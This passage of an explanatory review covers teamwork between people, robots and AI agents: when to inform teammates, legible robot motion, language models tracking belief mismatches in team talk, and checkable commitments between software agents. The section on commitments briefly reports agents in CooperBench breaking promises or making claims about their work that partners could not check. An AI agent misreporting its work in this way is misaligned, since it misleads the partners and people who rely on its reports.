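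When the transport was likely to notice for itself, the best policy was for the escort to wait one step and send the message only if the transport was still flying slowly. The program found this policy, which combines a message with plan recognition, by searching all possible policies. The gain over calculating the benefit straight away averaged just 0.011, and the search took more than 150 minutes instead of under five seconds.

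These results also qualify the theory behind STEAM, which commits members to making sure everyone knows when a goal has been reached. In many of the 121 cases, the team did better on average if the escort sometimes did not inform the transport.

### Moving so that others can tell the goal

An agent can also inform its teammates through the way it moves. Suppose a robot is reaching for one of two cups that stand close together. The straight path is the most efficient one, but for much of the way it could lead to either cup. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) calls such a path predictable, because it is what an observer who already knew the goal would expect. A path is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it early. The usual measure of legibility is

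Σ P(*g* | path up to time *t*) *f*(*t*) / Σ *f*(*t*),

where *g* is the robot's real goal, P is the probability the observer gives to it, and *f*(*t*) is a weight that is larger near the start. A robot therefore scores higher if it makes its goal clear early.

*Anticipatory Human-Robot Collaboration via Multi-Objective Trajectory Optimization* (2020) takes its model of the observer from work by Dragan and colleagues. The observer assumes that the robot prefers short paths. For each possible goal, the robot's detour *d* is the distance travelled so far plus the shortest remaining distance to that goal, minus the length of the direct path from the start. The observer gives each goal a probability proportional to exp(−*d*).

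Suppose the cups are 20 centimetres apart and a metre in front of the robot's hand, one slightly to the left and one slightly to the right. The robot is reaching for the left cup. Its hand can go straight there or first swing 30 centimetres to the left. The table gives the probability an observer would assign to the correct cup when the hand is halfway there, with detours measured in units of 10 centimetres.

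| Path | Length | Two cups | Third cup 20 cm further left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 100 cm | 55% | 38% |
| Swings left | 112 cm | 73% | 28% |

The swing makes the path 12% longer, but makes the goal much clearer when there are two cups. With a third cup further left, the same swing makes the observer think that the third cup is the robot's goal. Exaggerated movement therefore helps only if the robot knows which goals the observer has in mind. The observer's position can matter too, so *Legibot* (2024) plans a service robot's path for a particular observer. Dragan and colleagues also penalize longer paths, because otherwise a robot could keep gaining legibility by lengthening its path.

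User studies generally support making a robot's movement legible. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites several in which legible movement conveyed the robot's intent better, and others in which it made people feel safer or more comfortable. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), a person and a robot controlled the robot's movements together. The robot inferred what the person wanted and moved in a way that showed its guess, sometimes starting slightly off the direct path. People could see sooner that the guess was right and leave the rest to the robot. This reduced their effort by 27%, while simulated users' effort fell by 47%.

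The benefit varies. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) is about robots that meet people in a hallway. As its title indicates, the effect of legible motion depends on whether the person is distracted and on what the motion is meant to show, which could be the robot's destination or the side on which it will pass. Amitai and Mirsky found that showing people what an agent has inferred also doesn't necessarily improve the team's results.

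### Finding mismatched beliefs in what a team says

When teammates talk, they often reveal that they understand the situation differently. In *Are you with me?* (2026), Kowalyshyn and Scheutz sort these mismatches into four kinds.

| Discrepancy | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Two members believe opposite things | One thinks a wing of a building is about to collapse, the other that it is stable |
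| Omission | One member lacks something that another knows | The leader doesn't know that people need protective gear near a spill |
| False belief | A belief conflicts with known facts | The navigator thinks lost hikers are to the north when they are to the south |
| Unsupported belief | Nothing confirms or refutes a belief | A searcher thinks they heard tapping |

In one study, 20 pairs of people had to find and photograph targets in a video game. One person had written descriptions of the targets but couldn't see far. The other had better binoculars but had to rely on the first person's descriptions. Each pair played four eight-minute levels. A language model used transcripts of their conversations to track what each person seemed to believe and count the discrepancies.

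It counted 1,447, or about 18 per level for each pair. Most were omissions, and pairs that left out a lot in the early levels tended to keep doing so. The number of contradictions varied more from level to level. False and unsupported beliefs were rare.

Kowalyshyn and Scheutz then predicted each pair's total number of discrepancies in the last level by averaging its totals for the first three. The correlation between predicted and actual totals was 0.56 (p = 0.01). They caution that this may only mean that some pairs always have more discrepancies than others. The prediction could still help an organisation decide which teams need training. It would be much less useful to an assistant that has to step in at the right moment, because it doesn't indicate when a discrepancy will occur.

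It is also unclear how much the discrepancies matter. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz compared them with performance for only two pairs, which is far too few to establish a link. The pair with fewer discrepancies scored 8 out of 19 points and the other scored 5. Some omissions are probably harmless, because people don't need to know everything their partner knows.

The method depends on how accurately the model infers beliefs. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2025), in *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind*, tested this accuracy with six recorded conversations between a person searching a building and a director with an incomplete map. Three language models, all now old, read the transcripts and, after every utterance, recorded what each speaker believed and intended. Two people did the same together. The researchers compared these records with ones made by people who had also watched video of the search.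 The counts below are therefore of errors in the records, not of misunderstandings between the speakers.

| Record made by | Contradictions | Omissions | Unsupported beliefs | False beliefs | Flagged errors that were real, first conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 181 | 394 | 645 | 18 | 155 of 177 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 931 | 930 | 1,510 | 25 | 383 of 528 |
| Gemma 8.5B | 813 | 1 | 446 | 5 | 147 of 186 |
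| People | 958 | 383 | 233 | 3 | 98 of 187 |

The people seem to have made more errors than two of the models, but language models also counted the errors. Each model judged its own records, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged the people's. When the researchers checked the first conversation by hand, almost half the errors Claude had flagged in the people's records were not errors. Without these false alarms, the people had the fewest errors in that conversation. The researchers did not check for errors that the judges had missed.

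The kinds of error also varied between models. Gemma left out almost nothing, while Claude left out hundreds of things and added even more that the conversations didn't support. The share of omissions in a study like the one with the photographers may therefore depend partly on which model is used to count them. A tool that interrupted a team over every discrepancy would raise many false alarms, at least with models like these. Asking a short question about an important mismatch would be safer than announcing that someone is wrong.

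### Commitments that a partner can check

Software agents can often verify a teammate's claim instead of inferring whether it is true. Many pairs in *CooperBench* failed because an agent broke a promise or made one that its partner couldn't check, such as "I'll handle the validation". A checkable version would name the function, its file, the input the function should reject and a test that passes only when the work is done. The partner would run the test before building on the work.

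A handoff, in which one agent passes unfinished work to another, could follow the same pattern. The first agent would list what it has finished, what remains and how to verify both. It would remain responsible until the second agent confirmed that it had taken over, much as STEAM's pilots confirm a plan before they start.

Checks also take effort, so the reasoning behind STEAM's rule applies to them. Suppose one report in ten is wrong, and building on missing work wastes 20 times as much effort as running a test. If the test catches 80% of wrong reports, it saves an average of 0.1 × 0.8 × 20 = 1.6 times the effort it takes, so it is worth running. If only one report in 50 is wrong, it saves 0.32 times that effort and is not worth running. The check also has to be independent of the report, unlike the household robots' agreement about the kettle.

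This protocol is still a recommendation, and the closest trials do not isolate its effect. Successful *CooperBench* pairs sometimes confirmed explicitly who would do what, but nobody assigned pairs to do so. Later teams with a leader, a shared task list and shared notes did better than ordinary pairs, but they differed from the pairs in several ways. A direct experiment would give all the agents the same tools and require only some of them to attach a test to every promise.

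How practical such checks are depends on the kind of work. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out that programs can verify the results of software work, and that errors there surface quickly. In law, a qualified person has to assess the result, so a promise to draft a sound contract is much harder to check automatically. Their framework, prepared for the Australian government, is based on analysis rather than experiments.

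They also distinguish deployments by who governs the agents. A company that runs every agent in a system can require them to attach tests to their promises and can give them access to the same files. Organisations that put their agents into a shared environment have to agree on such rules, and their incentives may differ. On the open internet, no central authority can impose a rule, so an agent may have to rely on a stranger's report that it cannot check.
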